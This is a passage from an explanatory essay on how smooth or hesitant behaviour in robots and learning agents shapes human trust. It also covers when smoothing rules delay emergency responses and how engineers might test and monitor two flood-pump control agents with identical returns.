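The flask result shows that smooth behaviour can lead people to trust a robot more than they should. The robot threw away the wrong object, yet 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. In an evaluation based on viewers' confidence, it would have scored higher than a robot that froze, even though a frozen robot would not have thrown the flask away.

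Some researchers use smoothness to estimate trust. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) includes an indicator based on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Such an indicator may help predict whether a person will trust a robot, but it can't show whether that trust is justified.

Hesitation can even help if it occurs at the right moments. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed robot-arm movements to express states such as confidence, hesitance and fear. The hesitant arm wavered between approaching an object and backing away. In a video study, viewers picked the intended state more often than any other for every movement. Bector and colleagues argue that a robot that always moves in the same way may look more certain than it is.

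Needless oscillation is also a concern because people readily interpret wavering as uncertainty. If a learned policy wavers because two actions are equally good, people will wrongly conclude that it is uncertain, and they may learn to ignore wavering when it does reflect uncertainty.

For language-model agents, the link between steadiness and trust is still mostly an assumption. In *Alignment in Time*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) base their method on the *peak-end rule*, the psychological finding that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. The method leaves the model unchanged and uses more computation to repair bad moments and improve the final turns. In 20 runs with small language models, it raised average quality by 0.079 and the estimated probability that a user would return by 0.061, compared with a simpler version. But that probability is a calculated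 score, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that they didn't test the method on people.

Their formula for the quality of a whole interaction also seems to miss the problem they want to fix. It combines the best turn with the average of the last two, so an agent with a quality of 0.8 in all eight turns gets the same score as one that falls to 0.1 for five turns in the middle and then recovers.

### When steadiness causes delay

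A rule that forces an agent to change gradually can be dangerous in an emergency. In the sepsis example, suppose the dose may move by only one level per four-hour step. A patient who suddenly needs the top dose gets the first increase at once, but doesn't reach the top level until twelve hours later.

The same thing happens in a car over a much shorter time. At 20 metres per second, a car that immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If a smoothing rule increases the braking evenly to that level over two seconds, the car needs about 44 metres.

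A limit on changes should therefore depend on the direction of the change and the strength of the evidence. A car might be allowed to brake suddenly but have to release the brakes gradually. Some limits also shouldn't be enforced through the reward alone. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that a large negative reward is not enough to enforce a strict medical prohibition, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere.

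### Choosing between two agents with the same return

Suppose a town wants an agent to control a flood pump. Every minute, the agent decides whether the pump should be on. The reward is −100 if the street floods and 0 otherwise, and electricity costs nothing. Engineers test two agents on 1,000 recorded nights, and both earn a perfect return of 0. The busy agent starts the pump about 20 times an hour, while the quiet agent almost never starts it.

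The two agents tie because the water didn't reach a dangerous level on any of those nights. The do-nothing baseline, which never starts the pump, also scores 0. The return therefore can't show whether either agent would prevent a flood, so the engineers need to test them on simulated floods.

| Agent | Further test | Result that would justify a supervised trial | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
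| Quiet | 300 severe floods, plus milder ones of increasing strength | It starts the pump in time in every severe flood | It stays passive or starts too late |
| Busy | The same floods, plus a count of pump starts | It prevents every flood and stays within the motor's limit on starts | It pumps too little, or can stay within the limit only by reacting late |

If an agent passes all 300 simulated floods, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such floods. If they tested only 50 and it passed them all, that limit would rise to about 6%. Both figures apply to real floods only if the simulated ones resemble them.

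If the quiet agent passes, its long inactivity was justified, and it is the better choice. It will wear out the pump more slowly, and an operator who hears the pump start will know the water is probably rising.

If the motor allows only six starts an hour, the busy agent needs a change before it can pass. The engineers could let the agent start the pump at any time but require each run to last at least ten minutes. With at least one minute off between runs, this permits no more than six starts in any hour and never delays the response to a flood. The engineers would then have to repeat the flood tests with the rule in place. If the agent passes, its remaining switches may be acceptable, provided that operators don't rely on them as a warning.

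An agent that passes the simulated floods should go through further trials before it runs the pump unsupervised. Zhao recommends that medical policies go through a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody carries out, and then limited use under supervision. For the pump, a silent trial could reveal faulty sensors and excessive switching. It would be a poor test of flood response, because if severe floods come once a year on average, a three-month trial has about a 22% chance of including one. It also can't reveal oscillation caused by the pump's own effect on the water level, since the agent doesn't control the pump during the trial.

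Monitoring after release has a similar gap. Zhao suggests tracking how often a system takes each action and how often people override it. This would quickly show if the busy agent became busier. But if a sensor jammed and the quiet agent stopped responding, its record would look the same as on a dry night. To check for this, the town's engineers could regularly disconnect the pump, raise the water around the sensor by hand, and see whether the agent tries to start the pump.
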